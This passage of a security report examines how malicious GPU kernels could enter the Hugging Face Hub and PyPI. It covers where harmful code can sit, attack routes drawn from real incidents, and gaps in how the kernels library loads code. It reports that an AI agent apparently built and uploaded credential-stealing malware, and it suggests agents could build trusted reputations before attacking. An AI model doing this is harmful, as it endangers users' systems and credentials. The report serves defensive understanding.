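# Malicious GPU kernels in public model repositories: how they get in, what they can do and how they are vetted

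## What a GPU kernel is and why people download compiled ones

A GPU kernel is a function that runs in parallel on a graphics processor, or GPU, the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in today's AI models. It is unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. A language model runs hundreds of GPU kernels one after another to produce a single word. One multiplies two tables of numbers, the next rescales the result, and so on through every layer. Most of these kernels come with PyTorch, the open-source library in which most researchers write and run their models. Companies, university groups and individual programmers also write their own, usually because theirs are faster.

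Since 2025, anyone has been able to download such third-party kernels from the Hub, Hugging Face's public site for models and datasets, and load them with one line of Python. That line runs someone else's code on the user's machine. Hugging Face warned in *🤗 Kernels* (2026) that a kernel has the same privileges as the Python process that loads it, so a malicious one "can do real harm". If the process can read a password file or open a network connection, so can code in the kernel package.

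### A million numbers on a GPU

Take ReLU, one of the simplest activation functions (the functions a neural network applies to its numbers between layers). ReLU leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. An ordinary processor, the CPU, would typically work through a million numbers in a loop. A GPU starts about a million threads, and each thread handles one number. In CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for writing, compiling and running programs on its GPUs, the function takes a few lines:

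```
__global__ void relu(const float* in, float* out, int n) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n) out[i] = in[i] > 0 ? in[i] : 0;
}
```

The word `__global__` marks this function as device code, which runs on the GPU. Each thread computes its position `i`, reads the number at that position in the input and writes the result to the same position in the output.

Starting the threads is the job of host code, the part that runs on the CPU. Host code reserves GPU memory for the output, decides how many threads to start, and hands over the addresses of the two arrays:

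```
relu<<<3907, 256>>>(in, out, 1000000);
```

This launches 3,907 blocks of 256 threads, or 1,000,192 threads in total. That is 192 too many, because a million does not divide evenly by 256. The programmer has to write the test `if (i < n)` to make the extra threads do nothing. Without it, they would read and write past the end of the arrays, in GPU memory that may hold other data of the same process.

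Host code is a normal program that can open files and contact servers, while device code computes on memory and has no ordinary means of doing either.

### From source text to a PyTorch operator

NVIDIA's compiler, nvcc, first separates the host code from the device code. It passes the host code to a regular C++ compiler, which produces machine code for the CPU. It translates the device code into PTX, an assembly-like intermediate language that is not tied to one chip, and then translates the PTX into SASS, the machine code for a particular generation of GPU. It embeds the SASS in the compiled host code as a block of data, often in several versions and with a copy of the PTX. A linker then combines everything into a shared library, a file that a running program can load (`.so` on Linux).

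An example in Hugging Face's *Kernel requirements*, the specification for kernels on the Hub, lists the hardware versions 7.0, 7.2, 7.5, 8.0, 8.6, 8.7, 8.9 and "9.0+PTX", where 9.0 corresponds to NVIDIA's H100. A library built to that list contains eight SASS versions of each function and one PTX version. At run time, NVIDIA's driver picks the SASS that suits the card. If the card is newer than the whole list, as the B200 is, the driver compiles the PTX instead, so someone vetting the kernel may not find the machine code that runs on a B200 anywhere in the downloaded file. A test on one card also exercises only one of the nine versions, and the file format doesn't require the others to do the same thing.

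SASS is also hard to read because NVIDIA does not document it and most of the CUDA software is proprietary, as Stapleton noted in *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* (2026). Stapleton nevertheless used AI coding agents to recover the instruction encoding of one chip, the GB10, by compiling small probe programs with NVIDIA's own compiler, studying an open-source compiler and experimenting on the hardware. The first kernel built this way ran on 26 September 2026, and by 21 October Stapleton's replacement for the CUDA software was running a 35-billion-parameter model without any CUDA libraries. A determined analyst can evidently work out much of SASS, but hardly anyone who downloads a kernel to speed up a model will try.

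PyTorch usually calls the library through a custom operator, a function that a package's author registers with PyTorch so that it behaves like a built-in. Hugging Face's *From Zero to GPU* (2025) contains a complete example, a package that converts colour images to grey. In its device code, each thread calculates the grey value of one pixel by adding 0.21 of the red value, 0.72 of the green and 0.07 of the blue. A C++ function on the host reads the size of the image and launches the threads in blocks of 16 by 16. A few more lines of C++ register that function as `img2gray` for use on data held on an NVIDIA GPU. A short Python file, `__init__.py`, checks that the image has three colour channels, creates an empty output and calls the operator.

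The user of this package calls one Python function and doesn't need to look at the rest. PyTorch's optimiser, `torch.compile`, can combine the operator with PyTorch's own operators in a larger computation. To allow this, the author declares which inputs the operator takes and which of them it changes. PyTorch does not restrict the C++ function to what the author declared, so the function can do other things while it converts the image.

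### Why users prefer compiled files

People want custom kernels because GPUs spend much of their time moving data. Hugging Face's *Kernels*, a page in the documentation of its Transformers library, attributes the gain to fusion, which means doing several operations in one kernel. Suppose a model adds a constant to a million 16-bit numbers, which occupy 2 megabytes, and then applies ReLU. Two separate kernels each read and write all the numbers, moving 8 megabytes in total. A fused kernel reads and writes them once, moving 4 megabytes, and the host launches one kernel instead of two. In its *Changelog* (2026), Hugging Face advertised speed-ups of 1.7 to 2.5 times over baseline PyTorch for kernels from the Hub. The entry doesn't give the workload or hardware, so the figures are best taken as what a vendor considers achievable.

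Many authors publish their kernels' source code, so users could build it themselves instead of downloading a compiled version. But local builds sometimes take hours, according to Hugging Face's *Why kernels?*, and can stop working as soon as the user updates PyTorch.

Compiled code depends on the exact software around it. The Hub's specification gives the example build name `torch26-cxx98-cu118-x86_64-linux`, which specifies PyTorch 2.6 (`torch26`), an older convention for how compiled C++ functions call one another (`cxx98`), CUDA 11.8 (`cu118`), an Intel or AMD processor (`x86_64`) and Linux. If one of these does not match, the library may fail to load or may crash. The GPU generation also matters. Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers, cautions that a kernel written for the H100 will probably leave much of a B200's capacity unused, and that one written for the B200 may not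 run on the older generation at all.

So someone has to produce many files, and users would rather leave that to others. Hugging Face showed its conversion tool producing 13 separate installable packages for the grey-image kernel, whose device code does one line of real arithmetic. A reviewer who took one package apart would have learned nothing certain about the other twelve. The number may fall because Hugging Face now supports a stable PyTorch interface that lets one build work with a given PyTorch version and those released over roughly the following two years. Different CUDA versions and processor types still multiply the number of builds needed.

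### How third-party kernels reach a machine

The newest channel is the Hub's own kernel repositories, a separate type that Hugging Face introduced in April 2026. Before that, kernels sat in ordinary model repositories, and the company planned to take those kernel repositories down from 13 September, according to Hugging Face's *Migrate from older versions*. To use a kernel, a programmer installs the Python library `kernels` and calls, for example, `get_kernel("kernels-community/flash-attn3", version=1)`. The library then downloads and loads the build that fits the machine. Hugging Face decides who may publish kernels, and by default the library accepts only publishers on a trusted list.

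An older way to distribute compiled kernels is the Python wheel, an archive containing a ready-to-install package, which users typically download from the public index PyPI. Someone other than the kernel's authors may have supplied the compiled file in a wheel. For example, *Flash-Attention-3 Forward-Only Kernel* on PyPI is a trimmed repackaging of FlashAttention-3, a widely used kernel for the attention step of language models, with a patch that renames its interface. A PyPI notice on the package's page says that one file was added more than 14 days after the release was first published, and advises users to inspect the files before installing. This shows that a published release can gain files after people have begun to rely on it, though it is not evidence of malice.

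Some authors distribute kernels as source code, which the user's machine compiles. PyTorch's *Helion x 🤗 HF Kernels* describes this for Helion, a language for writing kernels in Python. A Helion kernel compiles the first time a program calls it, so its author publishes only the source. The Hub also hosts Helion kernels, so not every kernel there is a compiled file. Users who take the time can read the source of these kernels.

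Kernels can also arrive with a model. A model repository may include Python files that define how the model computes, and those files can contain kernels or load them from elsewhere. Users agree to run these files by turning on a setting called `trust_remote_code`, usually to get the model to work and without thinking about kernels.

Someone who uses other software libraries may run a kernel from the Hugging Face Hub without having written the line that loads it. Hugging Face's *Kernels documentation* lists projects that load kernels through the Kernels library, including Transformers, which relies on it for optimised attention and other components, and Diffusers, which is for image generation. A kernel can also replace the main function of an existing layer in a model.

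Kernels are a small part of the Hub. Hugging Face listed 519 of them in about mid-September 2026, up from 96 in mid-June, while the site has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). The company also released 207 kernels for WebGPU, the standard that lets web pages use a graphics chip, according to *Introducing @huggingface/kernels*, Plushcap's summary of the company's announcement. Up to half of the increase is therefore unrelated to CUDA.

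Downloads are very uneven. Among the top thirty kernels on the September list, a ReLU kernel had 44,200 downloads in a month, about half the total for all thirty. FlashAttention-2 followed with 15,600 and a kernel for 8-bit arithmetic with 8,210. ReLU is the running example in Hugging Face's instructions for kernel authors, and PyTorch has long had its own version, so much of the 44,200 probably comes from tutorials and automated tests rather than models in production. All three kernels belong to `kernels-community`, a collection maintained by Hugging Face, and no kernel from any other publisher in the thirty reached 1,000 downloads. Most people who load kernels from the Hub therefore seem, for now, to be relying on a single organisation.

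That organisation may soon change hands. NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion and expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027, but the US Justice Department is asking how it would affect competition (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026).

### Where malice can sit

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants or alters a software component upstream and waits for victims to install it themselves as part of their routine. Compiled kernels would suit such an attack because users cannot easily read them, need a different file for each combination of software, and download new ones whenever a new version of PyTorch comes out. This is a reason to examine the route closely, but it does not prove that anyone has used it.

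In a typical compiled package, harmful code could sit in the Python wrapper, in the compiled host library or in the device code.

| Place | Form in the package | Runs on | What harmful code there could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python wrapper | Readable text, such as `__init__.py` | CPU | Anything the user's Python process may do |
| Compiled host library | CPU machine code in a `.so` file | CPU | The same, out of sight of someone reading the Python |
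| Device code | SASS and PTX, stored inside the same `.so` file | GPU | Read or change data in GPU memory, or compute wrong results |

A malicious author could add a few lines to the grey-image package's `__init__.py` that send the user's saved access keys to a server. The Hub's specification would not prevent this. For portability, it limits a kernel's Python code to importing PyTorch, the kernel's own files and Python's standard library, but the standard library includes modules for reading files, starting programs and opening network connections. However, anyone who opened the file could see the added lines, and a simple scanner could detect them.

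The same theft could happen in the C++ function that launches the threads. The Python file would then look harmless, and the user would have to either trust that the compiled library was built from the source code published beside it or reverse-engineer the library to check.

Harmful device code could turn certain pixels the wrong shade of grey, perhaps only in images that contain a particular pattern, though it could not simply send the keys away. These errors would be a nuisance in a greyscale converter, but in a kernel that computes a language model's attention, the altered numbers would affect everything the model goes on to write. A security tool that watches files and network connections would not detect the change.

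Kernels distributed as source have no middle layer, or at least none that the author supplies in compiled form. In a Helion package, both the wrapper and the instructions for the GPU are Python text, and the user's own computer generates the machine code from it. Harmful code would have to be in that text, where a reader could find it, although a wrong constant in a long, heavily optimised calculation is easy to miss.

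## How a malicious kernel could get into a repository

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a malicious GPU kernel on the Hub, PyPI or any similar site. Hugging Face warned in July about malicious uploads and stolen publisher accounts, but mentioned no actual case. Attackers have uploaded plenty of other malware to these sites, mostly Python scripts and Windows programs, and most of their methods could also work for a kernel.

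The Hub has two checks on kernels. Hugging Face considers each request to publish kernels individually, and a kernel from outside the trusted list loads only if the user adds `trust_remote_code=True`. PyPI has neither check. People create 700 to 800 new projects there every day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). The difficulty of an attack on the Hub depends largely on whether the attacker can avoid its two checks.

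### A new account with an attractive or borrowed name

The easiest approach is to open an account and publish something people want. The project looks ordinary to victims and often has a name they were already searching for.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how attackers impersonated OpenAI's Privacy Filter in May 2026. They named their account Open-OSS and copied OpenAI's description page almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's own documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script from the repository. The script faked training a model, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. On Windows, this installed a program that stole browser passwords, Discord sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the command was on another site, the attackers could replace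 it without changing anything on Hugging Face. No kernel was involved, but the Python wrapper of a kernel package could fetch a command in the same way.

A campaign that began in September 2026 came closer to kernel users by targeting owners of GPU servers. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories, under seven accounts, posing as small test versions of the language model Qwen2. The most popular one contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and removed rival miners. The script ran only if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, and some evidently had, since Pluto Security saw machines mining. Users who turn on this setting for an unknown author's model may well do the same for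 an unknown author's kernel.

Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed the Qwen2 fakes because the scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the malicious part was new Python code. Hugging Face and the Chinese model site ModelScope deleted the accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The individual review of kernel publishers should help most against such repeat uploads, because an attacker can open a new account very easily but would have to apply again to publish kernels, which takes time and might fail.

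AI agents may also make it easier to apply for permission to publish kernels. On 24 November 2026 a new account published a fake Llama model that stole passwords and access keys from servers. JFrog, a company that scans software packages, concluded that an AI agent called ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested it, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the agent's own machine and sent its keys to Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model that set off no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The campaign used models rather than kernels, but Hugging Face has been adapting its kernel tools so that agents can write, build and benchmark kernels.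 An attacker could presumably use an agent to produce a respectable collection of working kernels before asking for permission to publish.

An attacker can also upload something that looks harmless and change it later. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes two "uncensored" language models from an account called Mir2k, stored in GGUF, a file format for running language models on one's own computer. Each file had a Windows program for remote control attached after the model's data, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. At first, nothing would start the program. On 26 November, the attacker changed each model's chat template, a small script that formats a conversation before the model reads it. The new template made the model begin every answer with a command that would start the hidden program if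 a user pasted it into PowerShell, a Windows command line.

The same account had created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models expected soon, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Reviewing kernel publishers before they start would not prevent an approved one from reserving the name of an expected FlashAttention release in the same way, or from building up a following with harmless kernels and then replacing one with a malicious version.

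### A deleted account's name

When someone deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker who registers such a name can take over programs that still refer to it.

What victims notice depends on how the original owner left. If the owner deleted the account, programs that load its models fail with a "not found" error until the attacker uploads a model under the old name. If the owner first transferred the models to another account, the programs keep working because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. Once the attacker registers the old name and uploads a model with the same title, the redirect no longer applies, and the programs load the attacker's version without interruption.

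Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services on which customers can run models from Hugging Face. On each service, the researchers found several models whose authors had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the abandoned account names, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them, and deployed it. Both times they gained access to the system running the model, though on Vertex AI this was a container with limited reach. They removed the code afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could register. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models without an owner.

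This demonstration used models, but kernels are also addressed by account name and kernel name. The new owner of a deleted name should still need permission to publish kernels. The dangerous case would be a name that had belonged to a trusted publisher. If the trusted list went by name alone and still included the deleted organisation, the attacker's kernel would be treated as trusted and load without `trust_remote_code`.

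### Stolen publisher credentials

Someone who steals a trusted publisher's password or access token avoids both checks. They can upload a malicious kernel under the publisher's name, and users will load it with the same line of code as before. Since `kernels-community` accounts for most kernel downloads on the Hub, an attacker could reach most users with one stolen token. Hugging Face has started signing kernels because of this threat.

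The best-documented precedent is the attack on LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs use many different language models. On 24 March 2026 at 10:39 UTC, attackers uploaded a malicious version to PyPI, followed by a second soon afterwards. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords and cloud credentials. The attackers apparently bypassed the project's normal release process and uploaded the packages directly. They did not change the public source code on GitHub, so people who installed from there were safe, but reading that code would not have revealed the malware in the PyPI packages.

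This attack did not involve a kernel either. The malicious code was written in Python, so investigators could find it faster than they could have in a compiled library.

LiteLLM reports that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure fits its download data better. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or at most about 2,000 times a minute. At that rate, there would have been about 80,000 downloads in 40 minutes, even if every one was of a malicious version, but PyPI counted more than 119,000.

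According to PyPI, most of the malware it sees arrives as new packages that nobody uses yet. An attacker who takes over an established package instead reaches its existing users at once. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs during the attack fetched the newest version automatically. The first complaint arrived after 79 minutes. According to The Next Web (2026), attackers also took over Bitwarden's command-line tool for 90 minutes in April and PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, for 42 minutes a few days later.

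The malware collects the credentials that developers use to publish their own packages, so one theft can lead to another. A kernel author who installed LiteLLM while the compromised version was available could have had their Hugging Face token stolen, even if the attackers were not targeting them.

### A pull request with altered binaries

An attacker could submit a malicious kernel through a pull request, which is a proposal to change someone else's repository. The attacker needs a maintainer to accept it, but doesn't need the publisher's password. To users, the change then looks like a routine update from a publisher they already trust.

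Changes to a compiled library are harder to review than changes to source code, which a maintainer can compare line by line. Even a small change to the source, or a different compiler version, can change much of the compiled file. An offer of new binaries could also seem natural, because kernels need so many separate builds that a stranger who contributes the missing ones appears to be helping. A careful maintainer would accept only source code and compile it themselves.

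HiddenLayer demonstrated a related attack on models, according to Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks*. Hugging Face ran a service that converted models to Safetensors, a format designed to store a model's weights without executable code. HiddenLayer found that an attacker could use the service to send malicious pull requests to any repository on the site. The requests would have come from Hugging Face's service, so a maintainer would have had little reason to be suspicious. The article does not mention any real attack that used this method, and the method did not involve kernels. Whether pull requests are a realistic route for kernels also depends on who the Hub allows to propose changes to a kernel repository.

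### A compromised build machine

Many projects use an automated service to compile and publish their releases. An attacker who controls the build machine can add code after the machine fetches the clean source and before it publishes the compiled library. Victims see an official release from the correct account. If the build service also signs the files, the malicious release has a valid signature.

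In December 2024, attackers got into the automated GitHub build process for Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition. Official releases then went out with a cryptocurrency miner inside, though they contained no malicious kernel. PyPI analyzed the incident as a supply-chain attack.

The attack on LiteLLM also went through a build machine, but the attackers used it to steal credentials rather than to alter the build. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, named three weaknesses in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). Every step of the build shared one environment. That environment stored long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The build also installed whatever version of Trivy, a security scanner, was current. After attackers compromised Trivy, the scanner ran on LiteLLM's build machine and could read the passwords.

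A kernel release consists of many builds, so an attacker with access to the build machine could alter only the one for a particular combination of PyTorch and CUDA versions. Most users and reviewers would then never load the altered file.

### A compromised dependency

LiteLLM's build used Trivy, and other software, including frameworks for AI agents, depends on LiteLLM. Some people therefore received the malware without choosing to install either of them. To attack a kernel this way, someone would have to control a component that the kernel's author compiles into it, a tool used in the build, or another package that the user installs with it.

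Kernels on the Hub are less exposed to other people's code at run time than most Python packages, because there are limits on what their Python code may import. But the compiled part can still contain other people's code. If the author compiles a C++ library into the kernel, the library becomes part of the `.so` file, and users can't easily tell which version it was. Kernels on PyPI can also require any number of other packages.

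The incident closest to GPU kernels so far involved a dependency. In 2022, PyTorch's daily preview versions needed `torchtriton`, a package for Triton, which is a language and compiler for writing kernels. PyTorch hosted the package on its own server, but in late December an attacker uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI. The installer gave PyPI's copy priority, so people who installed the preview on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the attacker's package. The malware in it was an ordinary CPU program rather than a GPU kernel, and it collected information about the computer, along with files such as SSH keys, and sent them off the machine.

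Security researchers call this dependency confusion. The software security company Checkmarx has described a similar problem with models. A program may load a model using a name that the programmer meant to refer to a folder on their own computer. If the folder isn't there, the program can download a model with that name from Hugging Face, and an attacker may own that model.

A kernel can also be a dependency that the user didn't choose, as when Transformers loads one to speed up a model. According to Pluto Security, until version 5.3.0 in March 2026, a flaw in Transformers (CVE-2026-4372) allowed a model's configuration file to make the library load malicious code this way.

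### A breach of the hosting site

An intruder who could write to the Hub's storage could put malicious code in a kernel without deceiving its publisher or stealing a token. Users would see the usual page, publisher and kernel name. The intruder might also be able to add an organisation to the trusted list.

Hugging Face suffered an intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). The company also verified that its published packages and container images were clean. The disclosure does not suggest that the intruder altered a kernel, but it does not mention kernel repositories separately, so it is unclear whether the company counted them among the models or checked them at all.

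### Why download counts are not victim counts

News about malicious models usually leads with the number of downloads, which says little about how many people the attack harmed.

| Case | Reported downloads | What is known about victims |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter | About 244,000 in under 18 hours | HiddenLayer considers the count almost certainly inflated |
| Most popular fake Qwen2 model | 28,412 by 28 October 2026 | Pluto Security saw nine machines start mining together |
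| LiteLLM | More than 119,000 | Up to 500,000 credentials may have leaked, according to The Next Web |
| Five malicious GGUF models | 2,428 by 27 November 2026 | Düzgün notes that the number of users may be lower |

Attackers can inflate a repository's download count themselves. The fake Privacy Filter reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending repositories, which must have made it look trustworthy. It had 667 likes, 657 of them from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns, one of which was a first name, a last name and three digits. Whoever created those accounts could probably have inflated the download count too.

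Several genuine downloads can also come from the same user. A company's server may reinstall its software for every test, and each installation can count as a new download. There can be more victims than downloads, because a company may download a file once and copy it to hundreds of machines.

Many people who download malware never run it. The Privacy Filter script failed on Linux and macOS. Mir2k models downloaded before 26 November contained the hidden program but not the command to start it, and people who downloaded them later still had to paste that command into PowerShell. The title of Düzgün's report nevertheless refers to more than 2,400 "victims".

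An attacker's earnings can be a better clue than download counts to how much mining took place. Pluto Security estimated that the main wallet behind the fake Qwen2 models had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency, as Antipov reported. The campaign's repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, so the attacker earned roughly 16 cents per download. Few of those downloads can have led to a powerful server mining for long. The nine machines, which seemed to belong to one cluster, stopped after about six minutes, possibly because an administrator noticed. But a small profit from mining doesn't rule out more serious damage, since some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

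Download counts also stop being useful once a site removes the files. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five GGUF repositories by 29 November, but that one of the files was still available that day on Ollama, another model download site, where it had 173 downloads. Copies that people had already downloaded stayed on their computers.

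### How much the lack of a known case tells us

The lack of a known malicious kernel is less reassuring because not many people have looked for one. Düzgün's scan on 26 November covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, but Düzgün describes checking for altered chat templates and data hidden in GGUF files, which would not reveal malicious machine code in a `.so` file. Kernels have also had their own type of repository since April, so a scan of model repositories would miss most or all of them.

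Broader scanners, by contrast, flag far more than anyone can investigate. Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, reported unsafe or suspicious findings in about 51,700 models out of more than four million, according to The Next Web. Only some of these will be attacks. JFrog found roughly 100 suspicious models in 2024 and considered 10 of them "truly malicious", according to an Ars Technica article reposted by HITB (2024). Most of the others appeared to be harmless experiments by researchers or curious users.

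There are also very few kernels to attack. Pluto Security, JFrog and Düzgün together reported 49 malicious repositories in October and November, or about one for every 67,000 model repositories on the site. If kernels were malicious at the same rate, the chance of finding even one among the 519 that Hugging Face listed in September would be less than 1%. Investigators surely missed some malicious models, so the real rate is higher, but it would have to be much higher for finding no malicious kernels to be surprising. So far, the lack of malicious kernels is probably better evidence that there are few kernels to attack than that the Hub's checks work.

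Investigators were also lucky in some of these cases. Pluto Security found the first fake Qwen2 models through backup files the attacker had accidentally left in a test account, and JFrog identified the AI agent because the agent had leaked its own keys. In both cases the malware also did things security tools can look for, such as installing a miner or uploading stolen data. A kernel that only changed a model's calculations would do neither, and the first sign of it might be a model that sometimes gives strange answers.

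## What runs when a kernel is loaded

A publisher's code first runs on the user's CPU, while Python is importing the kernel and before the kernel has done any work on the GPU. This matters because people often judge a new kernel by comparing its results with PyTorch's. The following program, adapted from Hugging Face's *Kernels API Reference*, applies a ReLU kernel to a table of 200 random numbers:

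```
relu_kernel = get_kernel("kernels-community/relu", version=1)
numbers = torch.randn(20, 10, device="cuda")
result = torch.empty_like(numbers)
relu_kernel.relu(result, numbers)
```

The first line covers the first four steps below, and the last line covers the other two.

| Step | Whose code runs | Processor | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the version and check the publisher | Hugging Face's `kernels` library | CPU | Those of the user's Python process |
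| Choose and download a build | Hugging Face's `kernels` library | CPU | The same |
| Import `__init__.py` | The publisher's Python | CPU | The same |
| Load the compiled library and register its operators | The publisher's machine code | CPU | The same |
| Call the operator | The publisher's host function | CPU | The same |
| Calculate the result | The publisher's device code | GPU | GPU memory, with no ordinary access to files or the network |

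On a researcher's workstation, the Python process usually runs under the researcher's own account, so the kernel's host code can read their SSH keys and saved Hugging Face token. That code also shares memory with PyTorch, so it can read the model's inputs and outputs.

### Finding the version and checking the publisher

A kernel repository keeps each major version in its own branch, such as `v1`. According to Hugging Face's *Quickstart*, `version=1` fetches the latest build from that branch, so the same program can load different code at different times. Publishers have to raise the version number if they make an incompatible change to how programs call the kernel, or if they add a feature that some builds will not receive. They can rewrite the calculation or the Python wrapper without raising it, and so could anyone who stole a publisher's token.

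Users can avoid this by setting `revision` to a commit identifier (a commit is a saved state of the repository) instead of passing `version`. `revision` also accepts a branch or tag name, but a publisher can move those to different code.

The library then checks whether loading can continue. Since version 0.14 it has loaded kernels only from the Hub's separate kernel repositories. It also checks the publisher against the trusted list, unless the user has set `trust_remote_code=True`.

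This setting controls only whether the kernel may load. It does not restrict what the kernel can do afterwards, and a kernel from a trusted publisher has the same permissions as one from any other publisher. The setting's name is also misleading, because a trusted publisher's kernel is remote code too, and it loads by default even with the setting off.

Transformers has its own `trust_remote_code` setting for models and a separate setting, `allow_all_kernels`, for attention kernels. Hugging Face's *Loading kernels* explains that users must set `allow_all_kernels=True` to load any attention kernel from outside `kernels-community`. The flaw that Pluto Security found in Transformers could be exploited even with `trust_remote_code` off.

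The `kernels` library will eventually let users pass a list of approved signers to `trust_remote_code`. For now, if a user passes a list, the library gives a warning and checks the publisher as usual.

The function for loading kernels already on the user's disk, `get_local_kernel`, takes a folder and optionally a type of hardware. It has no `trust_remote_code` argument, so someone who copies a stranger's repository by hand can load it this way without opting in. Transformers had a similar gap for a type of script that controls text generation, which its developers closed in June 2026. The library had been treating any local folder as trusted, according to the commit message in SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`*.

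### Choosing a build

The library next compares the available builds with the user's machine. In Hugging Face's example, on a Linux computer with an ARM processor, the library accepts `torch212-cxx11-cu130-aarch64-linux`. It rejects two Windows builds because they are for a different processor and several Mac builds because they are for a different operating system. Users can call `get_kernel_variants` to see these decisions before loading anything.

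Each build has its own folder. For the ReLU kernel, one might look like this:

```
build/torch212-cxx11-cu130-aarch64-linux/
    __init__.py
    metadata.json
    metadata.json.sigstore
    _relu_cuda_30dc0ae.abi3.so
    relu/__init__.py
```

Each build's folder contains its own copy of the Python wrapper, so a kernel with 13 builds has at least 13 copies, which may differ. A reviewer also has to read a second `__init__.py` in each build, which is in a subfolder named after the repository and is needed for older versions of the `kernels` library.

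`metadata.json` gives the kernel's name, version, licence, hardware type and any Python packages it needs. It also gives an identifier, such as `_relu_cuda_30dc0ae`, which has to be unique because a program may load several versions of the same kernel at once. Hugging Face's build tool makes the last part of the identifier from the Git commit the author built from. This helps authors keep track of builds, but an attacker could write any commit there.

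The `.sigstore` file holds a signature for the metadata. Users can check the signature with a separate command, but in July 2026 `get_kernel` did not yet check it when loading a kernel.

### Importing the kernel

After downloading the build to a local cache, the library imports it as a Python module, which runs the top-level code in `__init__.py`. Most of this code normally defines functions for later use, but any instruction outside a function runs immediately, so an instruction there to read a file of passwords would run during the import.

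`__init__.py` normally also imports the compiled library, directly or through another file. The operating system then loads the `.so` file into the memory of the Python process and runs any start-up functions it contains. PyTorch's standard C++ method for registering an operator uses one of these functions to add the operator to PyTorch's list, under a name such as `torch.ops._relu_cuda_30dc0ae`. The user therefore can't block all start-up code in the library without breaking the kernel.

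A loaded kernel shares memory with the rest of the process, so even an accidental fault in it can crash the program. Hugging Face has described one case, in which its build tool put a copy of the standard C++ library inside each kernel while PyTorch loaded another. Some recent kernels used functions, such as text searches, that set up shared data. With two copies of the library in one process, this could corrupt the data and cause a crash. Hugging Face fixed the problem by having kernels use the copy already on the machine. A malicious library would have the same access to the process's memory.

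When `get_kernel` returns, the program has not yet created the 200 numbers, but the publisher has already had two opportunities to run code on the CPU, in `__init__.py` and in the compiled library. Whether the kernel's results later match PyTorch's or the user finds an error and deletes the kernel, that code could already have sent the user's keys to a server. Testing an unfamiliar kernel safely therefore requires isolating the process before importing the kernel.

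A kernel that shows no suspicious activity during import may still be unsafe. In the last line of the program, PyTorch calls the publisher's host function, which launches the device code. The host function runs again on every later call, with the same permissions, and could do nothing harmful until the thousandth call.

### Which rules the library enforces

Hugging Face sets many requirements for kernels on the Hub, mostly to make them work on different machines. Only some of these requirements can stop a kernel from loading.

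| Requirement | What happens if a kernel breaks it |
|---|---|
| A trusted publisher | `get_kernel` raises an error unless the user opts in |
| A kernel repository, not a model repository | The library will not load it |
| A build that fits the machine | The library rejects the build |
| Extra Python packages only from a short list | The library checks the packages in `metadata.json` when loading |
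| Imports only from PyTorch, Python's standard library and the kernel itself | Hugging Face describes no check |
| Relative imports for the kernel's own files | The import may fail or find a different module |
| A unique name for operators | Two versions may clash in one process |
| Compatibility with older Linux systems | The author can find the problem with a command in the build tool |

The short list of extra packages has one for all hardware (`einops`, which rearranges tables of numbers), one for NVIDIA GPUs and one for Intel GPUs. The library checks only the packages the author declared. If a kernel imported another package without declaring it, and the user had that package installed, Python would normally load it.

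Hugging Face can't be enforcing the import rule exactly as written, because the rule does not mention `einops` and so would forbid a kernel from importing it. Strict enforcement would do little for security, because the rule allows the whole standard library.

Relative imports keep different versions of a kernel apart. A file in the kernel must write `from .module_a import foo` to get its own `module_a`. If it imports by the package's name instead, Python might find another package of that name. Hugging Face forbids importing by package name because it can cause bugs, not to prevent attacks.

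The compiled library is also allowed to depend only on PyTorch and the GPU libraries that come with it. This restriction makes the kernel more portable but does not limit what it can do, because machine code can open files and network connections by calling the operating system directly.

### Replacing a layer in a model

When a user sets `use_kernels=True` in Transformers, the library finds the model layers that have an available kernel and downloads the kernels it needs.

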